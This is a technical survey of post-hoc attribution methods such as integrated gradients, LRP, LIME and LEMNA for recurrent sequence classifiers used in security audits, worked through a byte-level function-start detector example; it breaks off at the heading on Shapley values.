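# Post-hoc attribution for recurrent and sequence classifiers, and its reliability in security audits

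## What a sequence classifier computes and what an attribution says about it

Post-hoc attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual decisions of a trained machine-learning model. Each method takes an input and the score the model gave it, and returns one number per input element, meant to measure how much that element contributed to the score. The models considered here are sequence classifiers, which read an ordered input, such as the bytes of a program or the events in a log, and output a class score for the whole input or for each position. *Tiresias* (2019), a paper on forecasting security events, lists several security uses for these classifiers, including locating functions in compiled programs and learning what a system's logs look like in normal operation. Many of them are accurate but opaque. *LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) describes security practitioners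 as hesitant to adopt models whose decisions they can neither follow nor troubleshoot.

### How a recurrent network scores a sequence

A compiled program is a long run of bytes. Most programs ship without the table that records where each function begins, so an analyst who wants to read one has to recover those positions first. Shin, Song and Moazzezi (2015), in *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to do this from the raw bytes. They encoded each byte as a vector of 256 numbers, all zero except for a single one that marks the byte's value, and the network output a decision for every byte. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the detector and give a seven-byte example, in hexadecimal:

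| Byte | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 83 | ec | 4c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "a function starts here" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Byte 90 is the x86 no-op, an instruction that does nothing. The GCC compiler often inserts a few no-ops before a function so that the function begins at a convenient address. The last three bytes form one instruction, which subtracts 76 from the stack pointer to reserve working memory for the function. The detector correctly marks 83 as the function start.

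A recurrent network processes such a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at each step. In the simplest version the update is

$$h_t = \varphi(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current byte, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous byte, training fixes the numbers in $W$, $U$ and $b$, and $\varphi$ is a squashing function such as tanh. A final layer turns $h_t$ into the score. Whatever the network retains of earlier bytes has to pass through the hidden state.

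When the classifier reads 83 in the example, its hidden state already reflects four no-ops, so the same byte can get a very different score after a different history. Another sequence from Guo and colleagues contains 83 twice: 83 c4 1c c3 83 ec 1c. The first 83 begins an instruction that releases stack memory at the end of a function, and c3 returns from that function. The detector marks the second 83, where the next function begins.

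Most practical systems use a refinement of the simple update, usually the long short-term memory network (LSTM) or its lighter relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). The LSTM's equations show where the dependence between steps comes from. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write the update of its memory as

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}.$$

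Here $z_t$ is the new content from step $t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the forget gate $f_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Unrolling the recursion from an empty memory gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (f_{t+1} \odot \dots \odot f_T) \odot i_t \odot z_t.$$

Every later forget gate scales what step $t$ stored, and each gate's value depends on the byte at that gate's step and on the state so far. If four later gates all stand at 0.9, about 66% of the stored value remains. If one of the four drops to 0.1, about 7% remains. A byte's contribution therefore cannot be determined without the rest of the sequence. The detector of Shin and colleagues is also bidirectional, with a second pass running from the right-hand end, so the score at 83 can depend on ec and 4c as well as on the no-ops.

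A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes the positions of an input together instead of carrying a hidden state from one to the next. It combines information from different positions through weighted averages called attention. The weights also depend on the input, so the effect of one element still depends on the others.

The function-start detector's performance is less certain than its headline figure suggests. Guo and colleagues report 99.99% accuracy at all four compiler optimisation levels. Koo, Park and Kim (2021), in *A Look Back on a Function Identification Problem*, attributed that number to how successes were counted. Most bytes in a program are not function starts, and each one that the detector correctly leaves unmarked counts as a success. Running the same code on a new set of programs, they measured a precision of 94.5% (the share of marked bytes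 that are real starts) and a recall of 86.1% (the share of real starts that the detector marks). They also found many duplicates in the standard corpus. In the portion they examined, only 12.1% of the functions remained distinct after they replaced constants and jump targets with generic values. A network can do well on such data partly by memorising it. An attribution can still be computed in these conditions, because it explains the score the detector gave, whether or not that score was justified.

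### The attribution vector

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be an input and $f(x)$ the classifier's score for one class. An attribution is a vector $r = (r_1, \dots, r_d)$ in which $r_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) uses essentially this definition, with positive values for elements that support the prediction and negative values for those that count against it. In the running example, $d = 7$ and $f(x)$ is the score of 0.99 at the fifth position. The detector outputs seven scores, each with its own attribution, so the attribution for 83 does not explain why ec received 0.01.

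Guo and colleagues applied their own method to the score at 83 and found that the most important bytes were the no-ops in front of it. This result describes the detector rather than what makes functions begin, since a compiler that never padded its output with no-ops would still produce functions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the general distinction in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Most attribution methods compute an association relative to a chosen reference, and reading it as a causal effect requires assumptions about how the data arose that studies rarely state.

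The definition leaves the word "contribution" open, and the methods differ in how they fill it. Many require the numbers to add up:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $x'$ is a comparison input meant to carry no signal. The literature calls $x'$ a baseline or reference, and its entries are the background values. Additivity alone does not settle how to divide the total. An attribution can satisfy the equation exactly and still be unfaithful, in the sense of failing to reflect what the classifier actually used.

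### Methods with and without access to the network

A model-agnostic, or black-box, method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. LIME and LEMNA fit a simple model to those outputs, while methods based on Shapley values, such as TimeSHAP, average an element's effect over many partial versions of the input. A white-box method uses the network's parameters or gradients. An auditor's choice between the two kinds often depends more on contractual access than on preference. Warnecke and colleagues point out that a developer normally has the parameters, whereas an auditor of a remote service or proprietary product may have only inputs and outputs.

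Three white-box methods are the usual points of comparison. The oldest and simplest takes the gradient, $r_i = \partial f(x) / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes as $x_i$ changes slightly. For a byte, the method takes the derivative for each number in the byte's vector and combines them. Where the function is flat, the gradient can be near zero even for an input that raised the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays level after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the score. The gradient can also be small when a classifier is confident. If a sigmoid produces the final score, its slope is $0.99 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01, at an output of 0.99, compared with 0.25 at an output of 0.5. Explaining the score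 before the sigmoid avoids this flat region, but not those inside the network.

Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the comparison input to the real one:

$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the flat example, with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so $r = 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole rise in the score. The contributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. For a translation system built on LSTMs, Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 points because the network was highly nonlinear.

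Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score at the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. At each unit it splits the incoming amount among the units below, roughly in proportion to what each had fed in. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i r_i^{(1)} = \sum_i r_i^{(2)} = \dots = f(x).$$

The rule holds only approximately, since the network's constant terms and a small stabilising term absorb some of the total. LSTMs also multiply signals by gates, and proportional splitting does not cover products. Arras and colleagues give all the credit to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that a gate controls the flow of information but is not itself information. A byte that matters only because it opens or closes a gate therefore receives no credit for doing so. Whether that is a fault depends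 on what the reader means by "contribution".

Sundararajan and colleagues warn against using attention weights as attributions. In an LSTM with attention, a token can also affect the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, so its attention weight reflects only part of its influence.

### Masking, background values and the deletion test

The obvious way to learn what an element does without gradients is to remove it. Deleting a byte shifts everything after it, so most methods instead replace the byte with a background value, which is called masking. The elements left unmasked are called the coalition.

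Masking can also be used to check an attribution produced by any method. A deletion test ranks the elements by $r_i$, masks the top $k$, and measures how far the class score falls. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall sharply, and by more than it does after masking $k$ elements at random. In the function-start example with $k = 4$, the test masks the four no-ops. A drop in the score at 83 from 0.99 to, say, 0.2 would be evidence for the ranking.

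The remaining question is what to write over the no-ops. Warnecke and colleagues ran deletion tests on four security systems and used three background values: zeros for two systems with hand-built features, the no-op instruction for Android bytecode, and an all-zero vector for tokens of source code. Each of these causes problems when applied to the running example.

- The byte 00 is not an absence, because x86 processors read it as code. Masking ec with it turns 83 ec 4c into 83 00 4c, which adds 76 to a location in memory instead of subtracting 76 from the stack pointer.
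- The no-op is 90 itself. Masking the four 90s with it changes nothing, the score stays at 0.99, and the test finds the top-ranked bytes to be irrelevant. Integrated gradients with the same background value would assign them exactly zero, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$.
- An all-zero vector corresponds to no byte at all. Sundararajan and colleagues concede the equivalent point for text, where the zero vector is not a valid input. They recommend it anyway, on the ground that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors.

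All of this applies beyond machine code. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where the score is 1. With $(0, 0)$ as the comparison input, integrated gradients gives each variable one half. With $(1, 0)$, it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the comparison input. Both attributions are correct, but they explain the change in score from different starting inputs. An attribution is therefore incomplete unless its comparison input is reported too.

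A harder problem is that the masked sequence may resemble nothing in the training data. The function-start detector was trained on compiler output, which constrained its scores only for similar sequences. Seven bytes allow $2^7 = 128$ combinations of masked and unmasked positions. With zero vectors as the background, no program could contain any of them except the original, but the detector still scores them all. So if the score falls from 0.99 to 0.2, either the detector lost evidence it was using, or the input became so unusual that the score would have changed anyway.

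Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection against deletion tests on images. They could think of no empirical test that distinguished between side effects of altering the data, flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for tests that compare rankings. If masking four random bytes lowers the score as much as masking the top four, the test doesn't support the ranking, and we can conclude this without knowing why the scores fell. Random masking is only a partial control, because masking one set of bytes may produce a stranger sequence than masking another.

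Masking elements one at a time can also miss elements that substitute for one another. Suppose the detector needs just one no-op somewhere before 83. Masking any single 90 leaves three others, so the score does not change and each of the four looks irrelevant, even though the score drops sharply when all four are masked. Model-agnostic methods differ mainly in which combinations they try and in how they turn the resulting scores into one number per element.

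### What an auditor asks of an attribution

Security auditors put four questions to attributions, and the questions demand very different strengths of evidence.

"Why this alert?" is the easiest question to answer, because it concerns one score on one input. For the byte 83, the proposed answer is the padding before it. The auditor can check that answer with a deletion test on the same sequence, and can rerun the method to see whether it returns the same top bytes.

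Explaining why a classifier made an error involves a claim about what it would have done if the input had been different. Guo and colleagues describe a sequence, 0f b6 c0 c3 83 ec 1c, in which the detector wrongly marks 83 as a function start. Their attribution singles out c3, the return instruction. A return usually ends a function, but in this program the compiler had placed one in the middle. This explanation is plausible, but to confirm it, an auditor would change c3 and see whether the false mark disappears.

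An artefact is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the real task, so deciding whether a model relies on one requires examining both the classifier and its data. Warnecke and colleagues found that a detector of malicious PDF files gave weight to the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which can hardly be related to malice. No-op padding is a less clear case. Guo and colleagues treat it as a well-known heuristic that a reliable detector ought to learn, but it is also characteristic of particular compilers, and by their own count only 30% of functions at the two highest optimisation levels match the well-known heuristics. The attribution is the same whether the padding is considered a valid heuristic or an artefact. To call a pattern an artefact, an auditor needs attributions for many inputs, the pattern's frequency in each class, and knowledge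 of the task from outside the model.

The last question is what the model does *not* rely on. A buyer may want assurance, for example, that a malware detector has no hidden trigger that makes it pass a malicious file. This is a claim about every possible input, which an attribution is poorly suited to support. The vector $r$ has one entry for each element of a particular input, so a trigger that does not occur in that input has no entry. A trigger that does occur may still score near zero, as each of the redundant no-ops would when masked alone. Even a thousand clean attributions therefore don't establish how the classifier would treat the next file, although a single well-tested example can establish that it relies on something.

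## Explaining one decision with a simple local model: LIME and LEMNA

Masking one byte at a time makes redundant no-ops look irrelevant. Another approach is to mask many random combinations of bytes and use regression to find which bytes the score depends on. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), does this with one linear regression. LEMNA, which Guo and colleagues built for security classifiers, combines several regressions and encourages neighbouring elements to have similar coefficients. In both methods the regression is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the classifier around one input, and its coefficients become the attribution. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists LEMNA as an explainability metric, but an auditor who chooses it from the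 catalogue also accepts its assumptions.

### LIME step by step

For a classifier $f$ and an input with $d$ elements, LIME works as follows.

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, each equally likely, and mask $s$ randomly chosen elements. Record the altered copy as a vector $z$ of ones (kept) and zeros (masked). The original input is all ones.
2. Send the copy to the classifier and record its score $y$. Repeat this $n$ times. The standard software for text uses $n = 5000$.
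3. Give each copy a weight $\pi_i$ that shrinks as the copy departs from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores by choosing the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2.$$

5. Rank the elements by the size of their coefficients and report the top few.

The last term in the fourth step discourages large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that it has almost no effect at the default setting of $\lambda = 1$, because the sum of 5,000 squared errors outweighs the penalty on a few dozen coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues instead keep the list short by selecting $K$ elements with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitting the model on those $K$ alone.

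For text, the weight depends on the angle between $z$ and the all-ones vector. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this reduces to a function of how many words are missing, whichever words they are:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weights fall as words are removed. At the default value of 0.25, a copy missing one of seven words has a weight of 0.96, a copy missing four has 0.39, and an empty copy has 0.0003. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. In one document they examined, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

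They also prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies $n$ grows. The number needed for the theorem's guarantee grows with $d^9$ and $\exp(10/\nu^2)$, and at the default bandwidth the exponential factor alone exceeds $10^{69}$. Far fewer copies may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any number an auditor could run.

None of the five steps depends on the classifier's architecture. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies the same sampling and regression to attention-based models. The method needs many queries, and an auditor of a remote service may have to pay for each one. Ribeiro and colleagues, working on a laptop, used 5,000 copies of the input to explain a decision by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds. Explaining a decision by an image network took them about ten minutes.

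LIME's default text version must be adapted for byte sequences. It treats each distinct word as one element and deletes all its occurrences together. In the running example, it would remove all four 90s or none, which happens to solve the redundancy problem. But in the sequence 83 c4 1c c3 83 ec 1c, both 83s would share one coefficient, although only the second begins a function. A sequence classifier therefore needs one element per position, masked with a background value instead of deleted.

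### Linearity and independence

A linear surrogate assumes local linearity and independence, and Guo and colleagues argue that recurrent networks used in security violate both assumptions. Local linearity means that the score changes along a straight line as elements are removed, among the copies with substantial weight. Independence means that an element's effect does not depend on which other elements are present.

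Guo and colleagues illustrate their argument with a product review that contains the phrase "not worth the price". Suppose a classifier scores the review for negative sentiment, and consider only the words "not" and "worth". The scores here are invented for illustration:

| "not" | "worth" | Classifier's score | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| kept | masked | 0.5 | 0.7 |
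| masked | kept | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| masked | masked | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With equal weights on the four rows, the best fit is $0.3 + 0.4\,z_{\text{not}} + 0\,z_{\text{worth}}$. The coefficient for "worth" is zero, even though masking the word in the actual review lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5. "Worth" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. Because the surrogate assumes that each word affects the score independently, the regression averages these two effects to zero.

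Local linearity fails if the review also mentions that the product broke within a week and either complaint alone is enough for a score of 0.9. Masking one complaint then leaves the score unchanged, but masking both lowers it to, say, 0.2. A surrogate fitted only to copies that lose at most one complaint gives each complaint a coefficient of 0, while one fitted to all four masking combinations with equal weight gives each 0.35. Both results are correct for their own neighbourhoods, and the bandwidth determines which one the auditor gets.

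When each element is either kept or masked, the two assumptions are equivalent, because a score that is not linear in the ones and zeros must contain an interaction, meaning an effect that depends on a combination of elements. To represent an interaction directly, a surrogate needs a product term such as $z_{\text{not}} \times z_{\text{worth}}$, which LIME's linear model lacks.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the classifier on the altered copies and showing that figure to the user. Without it, a reader of the attribution cannot tell whether the fit is good. In the table, the linear fit accounts for only half of the variance in the scores, which would be a useful warning.

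### How LEMNA works

LEMNA changes LIME's regression and keeps most of the rest of the procedure. Guo and colleagues argue separately for each of its two additions.

LEMNA first replaces the single linear model with a mixture regression, which combines $K$ linear models. According to the paper, the region around the input in which a complex classifier behaves linearly may be very small, and random masking easily produces copies outside it. One line fitted to all of the copies then describes none of them well. The paper claims that, with enough data, a mixture can approximate a linear or non-linear boundary almost perfectly. In its illustration, the classifier's boundary is a curve, the components form a polygon around it, and the side that passes through the input supplies the explanation.

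The second addition, the fused lasso, handles dependence between features. A recurrent network bases its decisions on features that occur together, whereas an ordinary regression treats each one separately. The fused lasso limits how much the coefficients of adjacent features may differ, so features enter the model in groups. Guo and colleagues expect a surrogate of the form $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2(x_2 + x_3) + \beta_3(x_4 + x_5) + \dots$, which would return the whole phrase "not worth the price" where LIME might return only "not". They add that "not" alone is a poor explanation because it also appears in praise such as "not bad".

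The complete model for a copy $x$ with $M$ features is

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k (\beta_k x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S \quad \text{for each } k.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, $\beta_k$ is its vector of coefficients, and $\epsilon_k$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_k^2$. LIME used $\pi_i$ for the weight of a copy, but LEMNA's published objective does not weight copies. For the function-start detector, the features are the byte values in decimal, so hexadecimal 90 becomes 144 and 83 becomes 131.

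To fit the model, Guo and colleagues treat each score as a draw from a mixture of normal distributions, $y_i \sim \sum_k \pi_k N(\beta_k x_i, \sigma_k^2)$. They start from guessed parameters and alternate two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation, or EM. The E-step computes how likely it is that each copy belongs to each component:

$$\hat z_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\, N(y_i \mid \beta_k x_i, \sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \pi_l\, N(y_i \mid \beta_l x_i, \sigma_l^2)}.$$

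The M-step re-estimates the parameters from those shares. With $n_k = \sum_i \hat z_{ik}$, it sets

$$\pi_k = \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{\sum_i \hat z_{ik}(y_i - \beta_k x_i)^2}{n_k}.$$

It then finds each $\beta_k$ by minimising the error on the copies assigned to component $k$, subject to the bound $S$. The steps repeat until the components stop changing. LEMNA then selects the component that best approximates the classifier near the input and ranks the features by that component's coefficients. Guo and colleagues describe this selection only in words. A natural reading is that LEMNA takes the component whose prediction at the input is closest to $f(x)$.

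The method has three settings. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own implementation, with slightly different choices:

| | Copies ($N$) | Components ($K$) | Bound $S$, sequences | Bound $S$, hand-built features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 500 | 6 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Warnecke and colleagues | 500 | 3 | 0.001 | 10,000 |

The bounds differ so widely because the 135 features of a PDF file have no meaningful order, which leaves little reason to give neighbouring features similar coefficients. Guo and colleagues found that results for the function-start detector hardly changed when they lowered $N$ to 300, lowered $K$ to 4 or raised $S$ to 0.001, one at a time. Each explanation took about ten seconds.

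### Why constant weights leave the average linear

The claim that a mixture can follow a non-linear classifier runs into a difficulty with the weights. Since each $\epsilon_k$ has mean zero, the model's average prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \beta_k x = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \beta_k\right) x.$$

The weights $\pi_k$ are constants, so the bracketed expression is a fixed vector of coefficients. The mixture's average prediction is therefore a single linear function of $x$, no matter how many components the mixture has. LIME uses the same kind of surrogate.

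A mixture of two linear components can match each side of the non-linear function $y = |x|$ and still predict it badly. With $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, components with slopes $+1$ and $-1$ each match the function exactly on one side of zero. If each has a weight of one half, their average is $\tfrac12 x - \tfrac12 x = 0$ for every $x$. At $x = 0.8$, the correct value is $0.8$, but the mixture assigns equal probability to $0.8$ and $-0.8$.

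The fit nevertheless looks perfect during training because the E-step's formula contains $y_i$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the sample $x = 0.8$, $y = 0.8$ lies exactly on the rising line and 16 standard deviations from the falling one, so the E-step assigns it to the rising line with near certainty. Every sample is assigned to the right component, and the error is zero. This assignment is the model's only source of non-linearity, and it depends on $y$. If the model has to predict $y$ from $x$ alone, its average prediction is 0 everywhere and the root mean square error is 0.58.

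The same reasoning applies to any classifier that always returns the same score for the same input. At each $x$, the mixture places probability $\pi_k$ around the value $\beta_k x$. It can reproduce a single score only if every component with positive weight predicts that score, so $\beta_k x = f(x)$ for all of them, and $f$ must be linear. The theoretical support for mixtures concerns a different task. *L1-Penalization for Mixture Regression Models* (2012) presents them as a way to handle data in which the coefficients differ between observations. Hidden groups in such data can give two observations with identical features different outcomes, whereas a deterministic classifier has no such groups.

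Weights that depend on the input would remove the difficulty. If $\pi_1(x)$ is 1 for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$, and $\pi_2(x)$ is the reverse, the average prediction is exactly $|x|$. Statisticians call this a mixture of experts. The LEMNA paper cites Jordan and Jacobs's 1994 work on hierarchical mixtures of experts, but its equations keep the weights constant. Input-dependent weights would also let an auditor test the surrogate on fresh copies, because choosing a component would not require the classifier's score.

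LEMNA can still improve on LIME when the E-step happens to group copies by region of the input space. We only need the coefficients at one input, and we know the classifier's score there, so we can choose the component that predicts that score. At $x = 0.8$, the component that predicts 0.8 has the correct slope of $+1$, while one line through all the samples has a slope of zero.

LEMNA's mixture model can also group the masked copies by score, which makes the coefficients meaningless. Suppose the detector gives 83 a score of 0.99 if at least one no-op remains and 0.01 if none does. If each regression has a constant term, one component can predict 0.99 for every copy in the first group and another 0.01 for every copy in the second. The fit is perfect, but all the coefficients are zero, so the component that matches the original input assigns no importance to the no-ops. One ordinary regression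 on the same copies would give them positive coefficients. The published formula has no constant term, which rules out this exact solution, but sorting copies by score still removes much of the variation that the coefficients are supposed to explain. A simple check is whether the copies with only a few masked bytes fall in the component that supplied the explanation. If they are scattered over several components, that component doesn't describe the neighbourhood of the input.

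In *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe a related method from the same year that also uses constant mixture weights. Its Dirichlet-process mixture needs only an upper limit on the number of components and estimates their weights from the data. Instead of the fused lasso, it uses several elastic nets, penalties that tend to bring correlated features into the model together whether or not they are adjacent. The method has a broader aim than LEMNA. They fit one mixture to many inputs of a class to find patterns that hold across the class, and they demonstrate this on images. To explain a single decision, they assume that one component is sufficient near the input. They concede that this fails in some cases and suggest combining the coefficients of several components there.

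### What the fused lasso does to a byte's coefficient

The bound $S$ limits more than the gap between neighbours. For any two positions $i < l$ in the same component,

$$|\beta_{kl} - \beta_{ki}| = \left|\sum_{j=i+1}^{l} (\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)})\right| \le \sum_{j=i+1}^{l} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S.$$

So no two coefficients in a component can differ by more than $S$, even at opposite ends of the sequence. For the function-start detector, $S$ is 0.0001, and a byte value is at most 255. Replacing one byte's coefficient with another from the same component therefore changes that byte's contribution by at most $0.0001 \times 255 = 0.0255$, on a score that runs from 0 to 1.

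The bound restricts a byte in the middle of the sequence even more, because its coefficient has to rise and then fall again to stand out from both neighbours, and both changes count towards the bound. The coefficient can exceed both neighbours by at most 0.00005, which adds less than 0.013 to the score. Raising the coefficients of all four no-ops by that amount, at a byte value of 144 each, would add about 0.029 in total. The bound counts a change that persists to the end of the sequence only once. If the average byte value is 100, a step of 0.0001 halfway through 200 bytes shifts the prediction by about 1. Under the published settings, a component can easily represent that the second half of a sequence matters more than the first, but it can barely represent that one particular byte matters.

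This conclusion depends on whether the program does what the equations describe. Rescaling the bytes to lie between 0 and 1 would tighten the restriction, since the largest difference in a contribution would fall from 0.0255 to 0.0001. Putting the scores on a larger scale would also tighten it, because 0.0255 would be a smaller share of their range. The form of the constraint is a larger uncertainty. *A simple and efficient algorithm for fused lasso signal approximator* (2010) uses the penalty form, which replaces the limit with two terms added to the fitting error: $\lambda_1$ times the total size of the coefficients, and $\lambda_2$ times the total size of the jumps between neighbours. In this form a small $\lambda_2$ means little smoothing, the reverse of a small $S$. If the program used 0.0001 as a penalty, neighbouring coefficients could differ with almost no restriction.

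The README of the released code, *Black-box explanation of deep learning models using mixture regression models*, doesn't settle whether the program applied the published bound. It describes the LEMNA folder as "Fused LASSO regression" and requires genlasso, an R package that solves such problems in penalty form. It gives no value for $S$ and mentions no rescaling. Guo and colleagues write that raising $S$ relaxes the constraint, which fits a bound and not a penalty. They also report that masking LEMNA's top five bytes left the detector's decision unchanged in at most a quarter of cases, so the rankings evidently contained information about individual bytes. Either very small differences between coefficients were enough to order the bytes usefully, or the program allowed larger differences than the published bound does. An auditor who uses LEMNA should check the spread of the fitted coefficients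 before relying on their order.

The README also raises a question about the PDF classifier, because the code fits a Dirichlet-process mixture to the scores of a group of real files, whereas the LEMNA paper describes using masked copies of one file. The two procedures measure different things, so results from one do not validate the other.

Whatever the value of $S$, smoothing helps with some patterns and harms others. Suppose only the first four of seven bytes matter, each with a true coefficient of 1, and that without a constraint the regression would recover all seven coefficients equally well. With a bound of 0.5, the best fit gives the four bytes 0.79 each and the other three 0.29 each, so the group is still clearly visible. Smoothing can improve the estimate in this case, because noise in the individual coefficients partly averages out. Compilers produce many runs of this kind, such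 as blocks of no-ops and padding instructions several bytes long.

If only the fourth byte matters, the same bound reduces its coefficient from 1 to 0.36 and raises the other six from 0 to 0.11. The fourth byte still ranks first, but the surrogate also gives weight to bytes that the classifier ignores. With noisy data and a tighter bound, the decisive byte may not rank first. Machine code does contain single decisive bytes, such as the one-byte return instruction c3, which Guo and colleagues blame for a false function start.

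Smoothing also produces ties, because fused-lasso solutions typically consist of runs of identical coefficients, and any ranking within a run is arbitrary. The first term of the penalty form pushes coefficients towards zero. LEMNA's bound has no such term, so nothing in its objective pushes the coefficients of irrelevant bytes towards zero. Warnecke and colleagues found that LEMNA marked a large share of source-code tokens as relevant, which they attribute to the fused lasso.

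More fundamentally, sharing a coefficient doesn't model an interaction. $\beta_2(x_2 + x_3)$ adds the contributions of two features, so the surrogate still predicts that each has the same effect whether or not the other is present. In the review example, forcing "not" and "worth" to share a coefficient gives each 0.2. Both words now appear in the explanation, which reads better, but the fit accounts for only a quarter of the variance, down from half. The fused lasso encodes a prior that neighbours matter to a similar degree. This is often reasonable for code and text, but it doesn't capture the dependence on co-occurring features that Guo and colleagues wanted to model.

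### How far the copies stray from the input

Both methods also assume that the altered copies lie close enough to the input for a simple model to match the classifier there. Random masking makes this locality assumption less plausible. LIME chooses the number of elements to mask uniformly at random, so the average copy loses half its elements, and copies closer to the input count more only because of their weights. At the default bandwidth, copies of a long document that have lost less than a tenth of their words carry only about 20% of the total weight, while those that have lost more than half carry about 18%.

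Guo and colleagues mask bytes as LIME does. If they also draw the number of masked bytes uniformly at random, about 25 of the 500 copies of a 200-byte sequence differ from the original in ten bytes or fewer, and about 250 have more than half their bytes masked. Without proximity weights, all the copies count equally. The mixture is meant to compensate for this by placing distant copies in other components, but the E-step assigns copies by how well each component predicts their scores, not by their distance from the input.

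Sampling copies closer to the input creates the opposite problem. Suppose again that the detector needs just one of four no-ops. A copy with ten of its 200 bytes masked loses all four about three times in a million, so nearby copies would almost never show that the no-ops matter. If the number of masked bytes is drawn evenly, about one copy in five loses all four, but 97% of those copies have also lost more than half of the sequence, so most of them look nothing like a program.

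If masking never changes the classifier's decision, the regression has little variation to fit. Warnecke and colleagues found that a surrogate needs the classifier to assign some of the masked copies to the other class, and that 5% is sometimes enough. With too few such copies, the methods can return attributions close to zero for every element. Warnecke and colleagues also found that the top features from LIME and LEMNA changed when the masking was repeated on the same input, and concluded that the locality assumption did not hold for all the models they tested.

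LEMNA also needs enough copies to estimate its coefficients. With six components and 200 bytes, it has to estimate 1,200 coefficients from 500 scores. Each component has 200 coefficients but receives about 83 copies on average. Without the bound, many different sets of coefficients could fit those copies exactly, and the ranking would depend on which set the program returned. A very tight bound prevents this only by making the coefficients almost equal. An auditor who wants to locate individual bytes needs a looser bound and many more queries.

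For the PDF classifier, a bound of 10,000 has practically no effect because scores lie between 0 and 1, so each component has up to 135 free coefficients for its 83 copies. Masking does not change features that are already zero in the file, so the copies contain no information about them. A close fit to the 500 scores would therefore be weak evidence. A better test is to query the classifier with new copies and see how well the chosen component predicts their scores.

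An auditor can avoid some of these problems by choosing larger elements. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the elements of an explanation to differ from the classifier's inputs, and for images they mask patches of similar pixels. In machine code the natural unit is an instruction or a run of padding. If the four no-ops are treated as one element, the sampler masks them together, and there are fewer coefficients to fit without forcing those of unrelated neighbours to be similar. However, the auditor has to choose the grouping in advance, and grouping by instruction can't show that the classifier reacts to a single byte within an instruction.

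## Dividing a score among time steps: Shapley values and TimeSHAP

Methods based on Shapley values divide a total among the input elements, whereas the coefficients that LIME and LEMNA return need not add up to any particular value. The total is the rise in the class score from a fully masked input to the real one. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing what a group of players earns together. In an attribution, the players are the input elements. TimeSHAP applies this rule to recurrent networks.

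### The Shapley value

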